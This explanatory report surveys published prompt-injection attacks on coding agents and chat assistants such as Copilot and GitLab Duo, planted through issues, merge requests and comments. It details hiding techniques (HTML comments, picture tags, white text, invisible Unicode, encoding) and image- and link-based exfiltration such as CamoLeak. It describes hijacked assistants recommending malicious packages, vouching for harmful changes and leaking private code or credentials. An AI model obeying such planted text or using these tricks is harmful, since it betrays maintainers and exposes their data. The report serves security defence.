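# Published attacks that used issues and merge requests to make coding agents write malicious code

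## How coding agents come to read text written by strangers

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read a software project and change its files, run commands or propose changes to its code. Programmers give these agents bug reports and feature requests to work on, and on a public project almost anyone can write those. From 2024 to 2026, security researchers published demonstrations of attacks that exploit this. They posted text on a project's page, had a developer use an AI tool on that text (usually playing the developer themselves), and got the tool to recommend malicious code, propose a harmful change or leak a credential. Attempts outside the laboratory are still rare, but most open-source software is developed with the openness these attacks depend on.

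### Who can write on a project's page

GitHub and GitLab are websites that store code and host discussion about it. Each project has a repository, which is roughly a folder plus the history of every file in it. A programmer changes the repository by making a commit, a saved change that records who made it and when. Commits sit on branches, which are parallel versions of the project. The default branch, usually named main, holds the official version. Sending commits to a repository requires write access. Collaborators, in GitHub's terms, are people an owner has invited and given that access. A maintainer is someone with permission to accept changes into the project.

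Everybody else takes part through issues and pull requests. An issue is a bug report, feature request or question, with a title, a description and a thread of comments. According to GitHub's *Creating an issue*, anyone who can read a repository can open an issue there if issues are enabled. Every GitHub user can read every public repository.

A pull request is a proposed change to the code. An outsider makes a personal copy of the repository, called a fork, commits the change there and asks the maintainers to merge it into the original. GitHub's *Pull requests* notes that people can push to their own forks without the original project's permission. GitLab calls a pull request a merge request. Malcolm's *Public fork MR permission clarification*, a proposed correction to GitLab's documentation, points out that people don't need to be members of a public project to open a merge request on it.

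Before a proposed change is merged, a reviewer reads the changed lines, comments on them, and approves the change or asks for another version. By default, any user can submit an approving review on a public GitHub project, according to GitHub's *Managing pull request reviews in your repository*, though collaborators still decide whether to accept the change. Maintainers therefore spend part of their working day reading free-text descriptions, comments, and review remarks from people they have never met.

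GitHub projects can now block some of the ways strangers submit text. Since February 2026 they can limit pull requests to collaborators or turn them off, and since June 2026 they can also limit new issues to collaborators. Projects are still open by default, and administrators have to turn the limits on, as Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) stressed. When pull requests are limited to collaborators, outsiders can still comment on existing ones, according to GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026).

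A project's maintainers write its README, the file that introduces it to visitors, and the visitors' agents read it. Nakibly and Babo (2026) observed in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that issues and pull requests reverse this, because anyone with an account can write them and the maintainers' own agents read them. An attacker who wants to target the project itself will therefore prefer an issue, since the agent reading it may be able to change the project's code.

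### Why the model may obey the text

GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* traces how an issue's text reaches the model when a developer uses GitHub's AI assistant Copilot in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. The user asks what an issue is about. The editor sends the model that question, along with relevant files from the open project, some details about the user and a list of the tools the model may call. The model replies with a request to fetch the issue. The editor runs that tool, appends the issue's text to the conversation and sends everything back. This loop continues until the model gives an answer instead of another tool request. The editor labels each piece as coming from the system, the user or a tool, but the server merges the pieces into a single text prompt.

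The underlying problem is that a model receives its instructions and its data in one stream of tokens, the word fragments it processes. According to Nakibly and Babo, the model has no reliable way to tell the instructions from the data.

Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. For example, suppose a stranger reports that a program prints dates in the wrong order, and adds a sentence asking any AI model that summarises the report to finish with a fact about penguins. A maintainer then asks an assistant for a summary. A good summary would cover the dates and perhaps mention the odd request. If it ends with a fact about penguins instead, the model has followed an instruction that the maintainer only wanted it to describe. The part of the text that carries the instruction is called the payload. Other instructions can be injected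 in the same way, and an attacker can hide the payload from people while the agent still receives it.

Databases once had a similar weakness, but programmers now have a reliable fix. A program can send the database a command with placeholders and supply the values separately, so the database won't run a value as a command. Language models have no such separate channel. The labels on the messages become more text in the prompt, and a model follows them only to the extent that it was trained to.

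In the GitHub researcher's 2025 tests, text returned by a tool could mislead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 into doing something entirely different from what the user had asked. The models often ignored a bare malicious instruction, so the researcher had to add tricks borrowed from jailbreaking, the practice of getting a model to break its rules. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed the best trained to resist, but GitHub reported that even this model could "be reliably tricked". All three models are now old. Better training makes a model less likely to obey a stranger, but the label still doesn't guarantee that it won't, so much depends on what the agent is able to do when it obeys.

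### Four ways to put an agent in front of an issue

The published attacks use four setups, which differ in who starts the model, whose permissions it runs with, and what it can change.

| Arrangement | Who starts it | Whose permissions it uses | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant on the project's page | Anyone entitled to use it, by asking a question | The asker's | Nothing directly; a person acts on the answer |
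| Agent connected through MCP | Its user, by giving it a task | Those of the user's access token | Whatever the token and the connected tools allow, sometimes in many repositories |
| Cloud agent assigned to an issue | A person with write access | Its own, confined to one repository | One branch, which it offers as a pull request |
| Agent in a code editor | The developer at the keyboard | The developer's | Files on the developer's machine, and whatever its commands can reach |

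A chat assistant answers questions about a project and suggests code but leaves the changes to a person, so the risk lies mostly in what it can read. TechRepublic's *GitHub Copilot Flaw Allowed Silent Data Theft* explained that Copilot Chat runs with the permissions of whoever asks the question. A question about a stranger's pull request can therefore bring the stranger's text into a session that also has access to the asker's private code. The distinction between chat assistants and coding agents is becoming less clear. The agentic chat described in GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* can write to GitLab projects once the user approves the call, so it counts as both.

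The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect a model to outside services. A developer connects an agent to GitHub through software called an MCP server and supplies an access token, a credential that lets a program act on a repository with set permissions. The developer then makes an ordinary request, such as asking the agent to look through the open issues. The token's permissions limit what the agent can do, and they may cover private repositories as well as the public one that contains a stranger's issue. Some programs require a person's approval. At the time of the GitHub tests, VS Code asked for confirmation before running any tool from an MCP server.

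The best-known cloud agent is GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, formerly Copilot coding agent. A person assigns an issue to Copilot as they would to a colleague. GitHub then sends the agent the issue's title, description and any comments posted so far, along with any extra guidance the person has typed. The agent works alone on a temporary machine for up to 59 minutes, opens a pull request and asks the person for a review.

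GitHub's Copilot agent has tighter limits than the person who starts it. According to GitHub's *Application card*, the agent responds only to users with write access, works in one repository, and pushes to one branch, which cannot be the default branch. Its commits name Copilot as author and the person who started the task as co-author. A stranger can therefore write the text of a task but cannot start the agent on it, so every attack in this arrangement has to get a maintainer to do that. GitLab's nearest equivalent, called flows, acts under an identity that combines a service account with the human user. GitLab relies on isolation for flows, and no person approves the individual steps.

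Agents in a code editor are much less isolated by default. They edit files and can run commands on the developer's own machine, where the developer's credentials are often stored. GitLab lists no sandbox or network restrictions for its editor agents, and relies on the user to approve terminal commands and any writing to GitLab. Some developers run the editor in a Codespace, a virtual machine hosted by GitHub. This protects the laptop but does not make the agent harder to fool. The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces* (2026) described an attack, since patched, in which instructions hidden in an issue took control of the Copilot agent in a Codespace.

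The MCP and editor arrangements overlap because an editor agent often fetches the issue through an MCP server. A case belongs with MCP if the attack uses the token's access across repositories, and with the editors if it uses the developer's machine.

### What the attacker gets

In the mildest outcome, the assistant shows a person a harmful suggestion, such as a malicious software package or a link to a page that steals passwords. The project is unaffected unless the person copies the code or clicks the link. The attacker gains credibility because the advice now comes from the assistant instead of an unknown account.

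An agent can go further and propose or commit a harmful change itself. A cloud agent normally does this through a pull request, so a reviewer can still catch the change, but it comes in response to the maintainer's own request and from a tool the maintainer chose. A pull request can also do harm without harmful code. If the agent copies private information into a public pull request, that information is exposed as soon as the pull request is opened, even if no one merges it.

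The worst case for the project is that the hidden instructions make the agent steal a credential, which the attacker can then use without the agent. GitLab describes how this could happen. An attacker hides instructions in a merge request on a public project, and a developer runs an editor agent to review it. The agent reads the developer's SSH key, a file that identifies a computer to a server, and posts it in a review comment where the attacker can copy it. If the key has write access, the attacker can now commit under the developer's name. The harm depends on what the credential allows (a read-only token doesn't let anyone commit) and on whether the project requires a second person to approve changes before they reach the default branch.

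### Agents that nobody starts by hand

In all four arrangements, a person has to do something before the agent reads the attacker's text. Build pipelines remove that step. Many projects use continuous integration, which builds and tests the code automatically whenever somebody commits a change. GitHub's service for this is called Actions, and a workflow file defines what it runs and on which event. Some projects have written workflows that start an agent whenever somebody opens an issue, to label it or look for duplicates. A stranger can then start the agent and supply the text it reads without a maintainer doing anything. A separate body of research covers attacks on these agents. Nakibly and Babo cite demonstrations that used only pull request titles and issue comments to extract credentials from agents running in Actions.

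Who starts a coding agent is a better basis for classifying it than the machine it runs on. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* states that the agent works in an environment powered by GitHub Actions, which makes it technically similar to the pipeline agents. But when a maintainer assigns it an issue, the maintainer has chosen that issue and had a chance to read it first. An attack on the agent in this mode therefore has to go unnoticed if the maintainer reads the issue.

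The same product can also run without anyone choosing to start it. In June 2026 GitHub introduced automations, which start the cloud agent on a schedule or when someone opens an issue or pull request, and in August it added comments as a trigger (*Trigger Copilot automations with comments*, 2026). These runs belong in the same category as the pipelines. According to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, they currently work only in private and internal repositories, and they ignore events from users without write access unless the person setting up the automation allows them.

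## Hiding instructions from people while agents can read them

A maintainer who checks an issue before giving it to an agent sees a formatted web page, but the agent usually receives the raw text behind it. People write issues in Markdown, a plain-text format that uses a few symbols to mark headings, links and code, and also accepts some HTML. When GitHub converts this text into the formatted page, it can leave out some of what the author typed.

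### One issue in two versions

In July 2026, somebody reported a bug to the project behind Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal. According to the report, the program crashed on startup if the user's API key (a password that a program sends to an online service) contained special characters. Nakibly and Babo found this issue in their census of hidden text on GitHub and reproduced both the displayed page and the raw text. The page shows an ordinary bug report, but the raw text also contains an HTML comment, a note that browsers never display.

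The comment addressed the AI agent that checks the project's new issues for duplicates. It said the agent was in a maintenance mode and asked it to copy the project's access token, in encoded form, to a place where a later step might publish it. That agent ran automatically in the build pipeline, but a maintainer about to assign the issue to a coding agent would have seen the same harmless-looking page.

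An HTML comment is visible in the issue's editor, but few maintainers would open the editor just to read a bug report. The bigger obstacle for an attacker is that some platforms clean the raw text before the agent gets it. On those platforms, the payload has to be hidden on the page and also survive the cleaning.

### The published techniques

In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits looked for a way to hide instructions in a GitHub issue. Its paper *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* describes an attack on GitHub's Copilot coding agent (now the cloud agent) that used an issue containing a request for Spanish and French versions of a small web application and a hidden request for a backdoor. The researchers worked through GitHub's guide to Markdown to find a hiding place. HTML comments did not work because GitHub removed them before Copilot received the issue. The researchers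 also considered alt text, the description that browsers show if an image fails to load. Alt text on an empty image stayed off the page but left an odd blank space.

The researchers hid the instructions inside HTML `<picture>` tags, which let a web page offer several versions of one image. Browsers treat text inside these tags as image settings and don't display it. GitHub's filter removed the outer pair of tags but left the inner ones and the payload, a forged conversation between the agent and its user. Stray tags around the message might look suspicious, so the researchers added false warnings about encoding errors to explain them.

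Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, published in May 2025, described other techniques, used in an attack on GitLab's assistant, Duo. GitLab pages can display formulas with KaTeX, a typesetting library that lets the author choose the colour of the text. White text is invisible on a white page, though readers using a dark theme would presumably notice it.

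Legit Security also used invisible Unicode characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some characters with no visible shape. One block of these mirrors the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation, as Nakibly and Babo explain, so an attacker can write a whole message that takes up no room on the page.

Two more of the company's techniques leave the text in view but make it hard to read. Base16 encoding writes each byte as two characters, using only digits and the letters A to F. A person could mistake the result for a checksum, but a language model can decode it. In another test, the company disguised the payload as part of a web address in a project's source code. Developers see long addresses full of codes every day and have little reason to study one. Legit Security planted hidden prompts in merge request descriptions, issues, comments, commit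 messages and source code, and Duo responded to them in every location.

### What GitHub's filters remove

According to GitHub (2025), its MCP server has filtered content by default since December 2025, removing invisible Unicode characters, unsafe HTML tags and attributes, and any text in a code block that the page doesn't display. In the company's example, a code block contains a hidden request for a list of the user's private repositories and a visible line that prints a greeting, and only the greeting reaches the model.

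In a November 2025 post on its security principles for the Copilot coding agent, GitHub said it would "attempt to remove" text hidden with Unicode or HTML tags. GitHub then claimed that this "ensures" the agent receives only what maintainers can clearly see. An attempt can't ensure that, and the picture tags had already got through three months earlier.

| Technique | What a person sees | GitHub's published filters |
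|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | Nothing | Cloud agent's filter removes it, though one report conflicts with this |
| Text among picture tags | Nothing | Got past the cloud agent's filter in August 2025; later descriptions mention HTML tags only in general |
| Description of an empty image | An odd blank space | Not named |
| White mathematical text | Blank space | Not named |
| Invisible Unicode | Nothing | Both filters target it |
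| Undisplayed part of a code block | The rest of the code | MCP server removes it |
| Encoded text | A string of letters and digits | Not named |
| Text inside a web address | A long address | Not named |

Encoded text and web addresses would be hard to filter without damaging legitimate issues, since bug reports often contain both. Nakibly and Babo found that invisible Unicode also has ordinary uses, in flag emoji and in Persian and Arabic spelling, so deleting every such character would alter what some people had written.

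GitLab told Legit Security that it had fixed both the prompt injection and the leak. The patch the company describes stops Duo's answers from displaying images and forms that point to outside sites. This closes the route by which the data leaked, but it does not remove hidden text from what Duo reads.

### Conflicting reports about HTML comments

Eight months after Trail of Bits found that GitHub removed HTML comments, the security engineer Aonan Guan reported that an HTML comment had reached a Copilot agent. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* confirms that GitHub Copilot Agent was among the three products he attacked. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a copy of Guan's post, describes the attack. He filed an issue whose visible text asked for debugging and assigned it to Copilot. The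 agent followed the hidden instructions to collect credentials from the machine it was running on and commit them, encoded, in a pull request.

The two attacks don't seem to differ in product or setting, which would have been the easiest explanation for the disagreement between the reports. Both targeted the agent that takes an assigned issue and opens a pull request, and both put the payload in the issue's description. The hiding place is less certain because ThreatCluster's copy is missing a word throughout, even in the name of the attack, and describes instructions hidden inside "an HTML" with no noun after it. The missing word is by far most likely "comment", since the gaps fall exactly where that word belongs. If the missing noun were a picture tag instead, the two reports would agree.

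The filter itself remains a possible explanation, but neither Guan nor GitHub has accounted for it. Guan lists three defences that he got around (withholding credentials from the agent's commands, a scan for secrets and a firewall), but the comment filter isn't among them. GitHub first closed his report, partly because it could not reproduce the attack, then reopened it after he showed from Copilot's own code that GitHub had meant to protect those credentials. Its final reply dealt with the credentials and did not mention hidden text. A working filter would explain why GitHub's attempt failed, but not why Guan's succeeded. The filter may have stopped working for a time, or the agent may have fetched the issue again with a tool whose output the filter didn't cover, but the published evidence isn't enough to tell.

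GitHub's documentation still describes the filter. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* gives HTML comments as its example of what GitHub removes from a user's text before the agent receives it. GitHub's application card lists the removal of hidden characters among the cloud agent's protections, but lists no such filter for Copilot CLI, which runs in a terminal, or the Copilot desktop app.

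HTML comments did reach Copilot Chat, which is a separate product. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* reported that Legit Security's Omer Mayraz used them to control the assistant's answers. He put the prompt in a pull request's description, according to eSecurity Planet's *GitHub Copilot Flaw Exposed Private Code in CamoLeak*. GitHub has since fixed the flaw, but developers who know that one Copilot product removes comments can't assume that the others do.

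### What people hide on GitHub in practice

Researchers have demonstrated many ways to hide instructions, but nearly all the hidden text that Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub was in HTML comments. In issues, pull requests and comments, their detector looked only for HTML comments, so the 2,281 pieces of AI-directed text it found there don't show whether people also used other methods. In the README files of two million popular repositories, they also searched for invisible Unicode, white mathematical text and text hidden with page styling. Of the 107 repositories with AI-directed hidden text, 105 used HTML comments, one used styling and one used invisible Unicode.

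That Unicode message asked AI models to praise a particular contributor's work and keep the instruction secret. The researchers decoded all 1,797 stretches of invisible Unicode in the README files by hand and found that nearly all the others were harmless.

Nakibly and Babo conclude that they missed little by searching issues only for HTML comments. They reason, sensibly, that these comments need no special characters or styling, and that projects use them so widely that one more doesn't stand out. But maintainers write README files, and most of the hidden text there was not an attack. A stranger trying to get past a filter has more reason to choose an unusual technique. The detector also didn't search for text among picture tags, the technique that worked for Trail of Bits. So the census shows that HTML comments are common, but not how rarely attackers use the alternatives in issues.

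Some attackers planned for filters. One filed the same request twice on a project, the second time with its characters obscured. Another hidden instruction was encoded and placed in a comment in a README. The comment already hid it from people, so the encoding was probably meant to get it past filters.

### Filtering by format or by author

Removing every HTML comment would be a simple way to stop the attacks that rely on them, but it would also break things that projects depend on. About 3.4% of the issues, pull requests and comments in the census contained hidden text, excluding routine markers from bots. Most of this text had nothing to do with AI. For instance, projects put guidance for contributors in their issue templates, and GitHub copies it into each new issue.

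Projects used two thirds of the AI-directed text to coordinate their own agents. In one project, an agent that wants a task posts a hidden claim, waits eight seconds and reads the thread again, and the agent with the first claim gets the task. Other projects use hidden comments to tell agents to leave a section for the human contributor, or to ask an AI reviewer to write in Japanese. A filter that deletes all hidden comments also stops these uses from working.

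Leaving the markers in place is also risky, because anyone who can comment can type the same ones. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. They did not test whether the projects' tools check who posted a marker, and they saw no attack that copied a real one.

They recommend removing hidden text written by outsiders and keeping hidden text written by the project's members and bots. But when an outsider opens a pull request, GitHub fills it with the project's template, so the project's hidden guidance appears under the outsider's name. A filter would have to compare the text with the template before deleting anything.

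GitHub's MCP server has a blunter, opt-in version called Lockdown mode. In public repositories, according to GitHub, it passes on only items from people with write access. An agent that requests a stranger's issue gets an error, and strangers' comments are removed from the threads it reads. This blocks visible payloads as well as hidden ones, regardless of how they are hidden. But it also prevents the agent from working on bug reports from the public, which is what many maintainers want an agent for.

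An author filter also has to check each person's permissions correctly. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) describes a flaw in Lockdown mode on servers shared by several users. The server kept using the first user's credentials to check permissions for all later users. According to Docker's *CVE 2026 48529*, an incorrect result could let an outsider's text reach the model.

GitHub Next, the company's research group, has built a more flexible filter for agents that run automatically. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* calls filtering by content "a cat-and-mouse game", because attackers can keep rewording or splitting their payloads. The filter instead ranks each item by its author's relationship to the project and by whether a maintainer has endorsed it. Merged code ranks highest, then material from owners, members and collaborators, then from other contributors,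 and then from people with no history in the project. The project sets the lowest rank that an agent may read. A maintainer can raise a stranger's issue to the approved level with a label or, if the project allows it, an emoji reaction.

Endorsement lets useful reports from strangers through, but it can also let hidden instructions through. Maintainers decide by looking at the page, so with a thumbs-up they can approve a hidden payload along with the bug report. The stranger may also be able to edit the issue afterwards. A project that lets maintainers endorse strangers' issues therefore still needs a filter for hidden text.

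## Chat assistants that recommended malicious code and links: GitLab Duo and Copilot Chat

Researchers used hidden instructions to make GitLab Duo and GitHub's Copilot Chat give bad advice and leak private data. An attacker who hides instructions for a chat assistant can do harm only through its answer. Bad advice is harmless until the user acts on it, but an answer that includes an image from the attacker's server, for example, may leak private data as soon as the user views it. The vendors' fixes dealt mainly with the leaks.

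### Two reports from 2024

In February 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger told GitHub that its Copilot Chat extension for VS Code could leak a user's conversation. *GitHub Copilot Chat*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes the attack. Rehberger put instructions for the assistant in a source code comment. When Copilot analysed the file, it wrote a phrase he had chosen and added an image whose address contained information from earlier in the chat.

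The leak works because a program has to request an image from a server before displaying it. An image address can have extra text at the end, which the server's owner can read in the server's log. If a model puts a password in the address of an image on the attacker's server, the attacker receives the password, even if no image ever appears and the user doesn't click anything.

GitHub replied in March that the bug was valid and that it was already tracking it, and confirmed a fix on 12 June. It looked to Rehberger as if Copilot Chat had stopped displaying images. *GitHub Copilot Chat* (Willison, 2024) describes a narrower fix that blocked only images from untrusted domains. Neither fix stops Copilot from following instructions in a file, a risk Rehberger considered impossible to rule out. Willison also listed five other products with the same weakness, including ChatGPT and Google Bard, so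 the problem was well known by the middle of 2024.

GitLab had received a similar warning about Duo through HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws to companies. *Prompt injection in combination with markdown links in Duo Chat* (joaxcar, 2024) describes an attack that began with a comment on a public issue, with the payload hidden in a collapsible section that had no title. When the victim asked Duo Chat about the issue, Duo offered a link that seemed to lead to a fuller summary. The link's address contained a secret token from an internal comment that outsiders couldn't see. Clicking the link sent the token to the attacker's site.

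In another version, joaxcar got Duo to fetch a private issue from a different project, though the victim had to ask two questions. The attacks worked about one time in three. Legit Security, which later attacked both Duo and Copilot Chat, gave no success rate for either.

According to joaxcar, GitLab would find it hard to stop Duo from obeying comments but easy to control the links. It could stop displaying links whose text hides their address, allow only approved domains, or warn users before they leave the site. GitLab adopted a form of the approved-domains option about a year later.

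### How Duo misled its users

Duo ran on Anthropic's Claude when Legit Security tested it in early 2025. It analysed everything on the page the user was asking about, including comments and source code, so an attacker only needed to comment on somebody else's merge request. The attacker could hide the comment's text by making it white or encoding it.

The victim then asked Duo for something ordinary, such as a review or explanation of a merge request. Duo read the hidden instructions along with the rest of the page and followed them in its answer. Legit Security reported three ways this could mislead the user.

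One payload was an instruction for Duo to include a malicious JavaScript package in the code it recommended. Duo did so, and presented the package as a normal part of the solution. Installing a package, which is a bundle of other people's code, can run its author's commands on the developer's machine.

Another payload made Duo present a malicious link as safe. The link led to a fake login page, where the user might enter a password. Duo formats its answers in Markdown, which lets a link's visible text differ from its address.

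Attackers could also make Duo describe a malicious merge request to a reviewer as safe. The evidence for this is thinner, because Legit Security gave it only one line, while it showed examples of the package and the link. This result may still be the most worrying for a project, because review is supposed to catch harmful code. However, the reviewer can see the changed lines and check them without Duo.

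In all three cases, a developer still had to complete the attack by accepting the code and installing the package, clicking the link and entering a password, or merging the request. Legit Security showed that Duo would give the bad advice but did not test how many developers would follow it.

### How early rendering leaked private code

Legit Security found the leak after noticing that a word in one of Duo's answers changed style while the answer was still appearing. This suggested that the page was converting the answer from Markdown to HTML piece by piece as it arrived.

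The timing matters because an HTML image tag is displayed as text inside a code block but makes the browser load an image anywhere else. A page that renders an answer before it has the whole structure can mistake one case for the other. Legit Security found that if a tag arrived before a code block began, or outside one, the browser could treat it as active HTML.

GitLab passed Duo's answers through DOMPurify, a widely used library that removes dangerous HTML. DOMPurify blocks most attempts to run an attacker's code in the victim's browser. By default it allows images, forms and links, because ordinary web pages need them, so it did not stop this attack, which needed only an image.

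The full attack combined this with Duo's access to private projects:

1. The attacker hid an encoded payload in the source code of a merge request on a public project.
2. The victim asked Duo a standard question about the file that contained it.
3. Duo, which had the victim's permissions, opened a merge request in a private project and read the code changes.
4. Duo encoded those changes as a string of characters and put them at the end of an image address in its answer.
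5. The victim's browser requested the image, which delivered the code to the attacker's server.

In the demonstration, the stolen code came from a private iOS project. The payload had to specify which private merge request Duo should open. GitLab's URLs follow a simple pattern, so someone who knows the project's name can easily work out the URL, but an outsider would first have to learn or guess the name.

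Legit Security argued that the same method would work on confidential issues, which can be more valuable than code because companies use them to discuss vulnerabilities they haven't fixed yet.

### CamoLeak

In June 2025, Omer Mayraz of Legit Security found that similar attacks worked on Copilot Chat, the assistant on GitHub's website. *CamoLeak*, which Legit Security published that October, describes how he took control of the assistant's answers and then found a way to leak data through images.

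Mayraz could control Copilot Chat's answers fairly easily because it read HTML comments in pull request descriptions. GitHub notified the repository's owner about the pull request, but the notification didn't reveal the hidden text. When Mayraz logged in as a different user and visited the page, the prompt affected that user's Copilot too. This first prompt was a harmless test. When he replaced it with more complex instructions, Copilot recommended a package called Copilotevil to a user who had only asked for an explanation of the pull request.

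Mayraz could also get Copilot to read one of the victim's private repositories and encode its contents in a link. He demonstrated this on a repository inside a private organisation. As in joaxcar's attack on Duo, the data reached the attacker only if the victim clicked the link.

Making the attack work without a click was harder on GitHub than on GitLab. GitHub's pages have a content security policy, which limits where the browser can load material from. The policy blocks images from domains that GitHub doesn't own, so an image tag pointing to the attacker's server would do nothing.

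GitHub lets people show outside images in README files through a proxy called Camo. When someone submits a file with an outside image, GitHub replaces the image's address with a Camo address that includes a cryptographic signature. A reader's browser requests the image from Camo, which fetches it only if the signature is valid. Copilot can't produce these signatures, so it couldn't make up a new image address with stolen data at the end, the way Duo had.

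Mayraz got around this by using GitHub's programming interface to get a signed address in advance for each letter and symbol he might need. Each address led to a transparent one-pixel image on his server. He included the list of addresses in the payload and asked Copilot to spell out the private text as a row of these images.

To leak the word "cab", for example, Copilot would place the images for C, A and B in its answer. The victim's browser would request them through Camo, and the attacker's server would receive the three requests in that order, which would reveal the word to the attacker. GitHub signed all of the image addresses, and none of them contains the secret.

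Mayraz used this method to steal the description of an unfixed vulnerability from an issue in a private project. He also got Copilot to search the victim's code for a key to Amazon's cloud service and leak what it found. Legit Security rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for vulnerability severity.

GitHub fixed it on 14 August 2025. Legit Security reported that GitHub had disabled images in Copilot Chat completely, and SecurityWeek reported that GitHub had told the researcher that Camo could no longer be used to leak user data. The two changes are compatible, and Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration* mentions both.

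Copilot Chat on the website still displayed images in 2025, which is a little surprising because GitHub had restricted them in the VS Code extension a year earlier. Presumably the content policy and Camo made images look safe on the website.

### What the fixes stopped

Legit Security told GitLab about the Duo attack on 12 February 2025. GitLab (2025) released a change to the chat window on 7 April, and Legit Security published its findings on 22 May.

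GitLab's fix cleans up links in Duo's answers before the browser displays them, except for links to GitLab's own domains. GitLab's developers wrote test prompts for several styles of link, inside and outside code blocks. One prompt, nearly the same as joaxcar's from March 2024, asks Duo to read an issue, summarise it and put the summary in a link to an outside site. GitLab therefore seems to have been responding to joaxcar's report as well as Legit Security's. If GitLab did nothing about these links in between, the weakness stayed open for almost 13 months.

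Sources disagree on whether GitLab also fixed the misleading answers. Legit Security wrote that GitLab had accepted the prompt injection as a security issue and fixed it. However, Techzine's *Vulnerability in GitLab assistant enabled code theft* reported that GitLab fixed only the HTML flaw and told Legit Security that manipulated answers weren't a security issue, because they don't directly lead to unauthorised access or to running code.

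The published change fits Techzine's account better. It checks Duo's answer for links and similar elements after the model has written it, so it wouldn't catch the name of a malicious package in a code suggestion or a sentence that calls a merge request safe. GitLab may also have changed Duo's instructions or its servers, which would explain Legit Security's version. But Legit Security described only the change to the chat window and didn't report retesting the misleading suggestions after it.

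GitHub's fix has the same limitation. Without images, Copilot Chat can't leak a secret through Camo, but it can still recommend a malicious package. Legit Security's post doesn't mention any change to ordinary links, so the version of the attack that needs a click may still work.

| What the assistant did | What the user then had to do | Did the published fix cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Duo recommended a malicious package | Install it | No |
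| Duo presented a link to a fake login page as safe | Click and enter a password | Probably in part, since it cleans links to outside sites |
| Duo called a harmful merge request safe | Merge it | No |
| Duo put private code in an image address | Nothing | Yes |
| Copilot Chat recommended a malicious package | Install it | No |
| Copilot Chat put private code in a link | Click it | Apparently not |
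| Copilot Chat spelled out private data in images | Nothing | Yes |

Both companies closed the leaks that needed no further action from the user. This was a sensible place to start, because a careful developer can refuse a strange package but can't stop a browser from loading an image. The fixes were also more reliable than training, because a page that blocks outside images prevents the leak even if the model follows the payload's instructions. No equally simple rule can block bad advice, since a malicious package looks much like a useful one until somebody examines it.

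### Hidden comments in Duo's merge request reviews

On 1 June 2025, ten days after Legit Security's post, the HackerOne user rogerace showed that hidden text could still control another part of Duo. GitLab users can ask Duo to review a merge request by mentioning it in a comment. *Invisible Prompt Injection Can Manipulate GitlabDuo Review for Merge Request* (rogerace, 2025) found that any earlier comment in the same thread could influence the review, no matter who wrote it.

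To hide the payload, rogerace used a wiki-style link, of which GitLab displayed only the label, a short greeting. The reporter had already told GitLab about this way of hiding text, but GitLab had closed that report without treating it as a vulnerability. The reporter agreed that this was fair at the time, because hiding part of a comment did no harm by itself.

The attack relied on developers' common habit of linking to confidential issues from public merge requests, for instance to explain why a change is necessary. Outsiders can see the address but can't open the issue or read its title. In the hidden comment, the attacker asked Duo to look up the titles of any linked issues and include them in its review. When someone with access to the confidential issue requested a review, Duo posted the title on the public page, where the attacker could read it after refreshing.

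GitLab's April fix couldn't have prevented this, because no data went to an outside site. Duo Chat shows its answer only to the person who asked, so an attacker needs an image or a link to get data out. But Duo posts its reviews on the merge request, where anyone can read them if the project is public.

The victim also had less chance to notice the attack, because requesting the review was enough to trigger it, without accepting code or clicking a link. But rogerace's instructions for reproducing it call for a project in a group that has GitLab's Ultimate subscription, or a trial of it, and has turned on experimental Duo features. The merge request also had to link to something confidential. The demonstration leaked only an issue's title.

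To check that the hidden comment was responsible, rogerace also requested reviews without it. In those tests Duo never looked up the title. At most, it reminded the user to check the linked issue.

A harmless extra instruction in the payload made Duo begin each paragraph of its review with a set phrase. So in June 2025, after GitLab's disputed fix, a stranger could still influence the wording of a Duo review with a comment that the maintainer couldn't see. The reporter didn't try to get a harmful change approved, but the same method could presumably have made a review more favourable. This result doesn't prove that Legit Security's original attacks still worked, since they targeted the chat.

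GitLab (2025) released a fix on 12 November, more than five months after the report. It listed the flaw as CVE-2025-6945 and rated it 3.5 out of 10 for severity. GitLab's notice gives 17.9 as the earliest affected version, while OSV's *CVE-2025-6945* (2025) gives 17.8. The notice calls the flaw a prompt injection but describes the harm only as a leak from confidential issues, so GitLab may have stopped Duo from revealing the titles without stopping strangers' comments from affecting the review.

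GitLab also patched a flaw in Duo with Amazon Q, a version of the assistant that uses Amazon's AI. According to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, a specially written issue could manipulate the assistant and might expose project data to people without permission to see it. Cybersecurity Help's *Improper access control in Gitlab Community Edition and GitLab Enterprise Edition* (27 March 2025) appears to describe the same flaw. It calls the flaw a prompt injection and lists no public exploit.

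### Duo flaws patched in 2026

In 2026, GitLab patched three flaws involving Duo or its supporting software, none of which depended on a stranger's text in an issue or merge request. VPN Central's *GitLab Patches Duo AI, DoS, and Authorization Flaws in CE and EE* describes one, patched in May, that could make certain Duo workflows run under another user's identity. Intruder's *CVE-2026-18252* (2026) describes another, published in August, in which a Claude agent in the build pipeline accepted configuration from a source that users could control, so a user with developer permissions could run commands.

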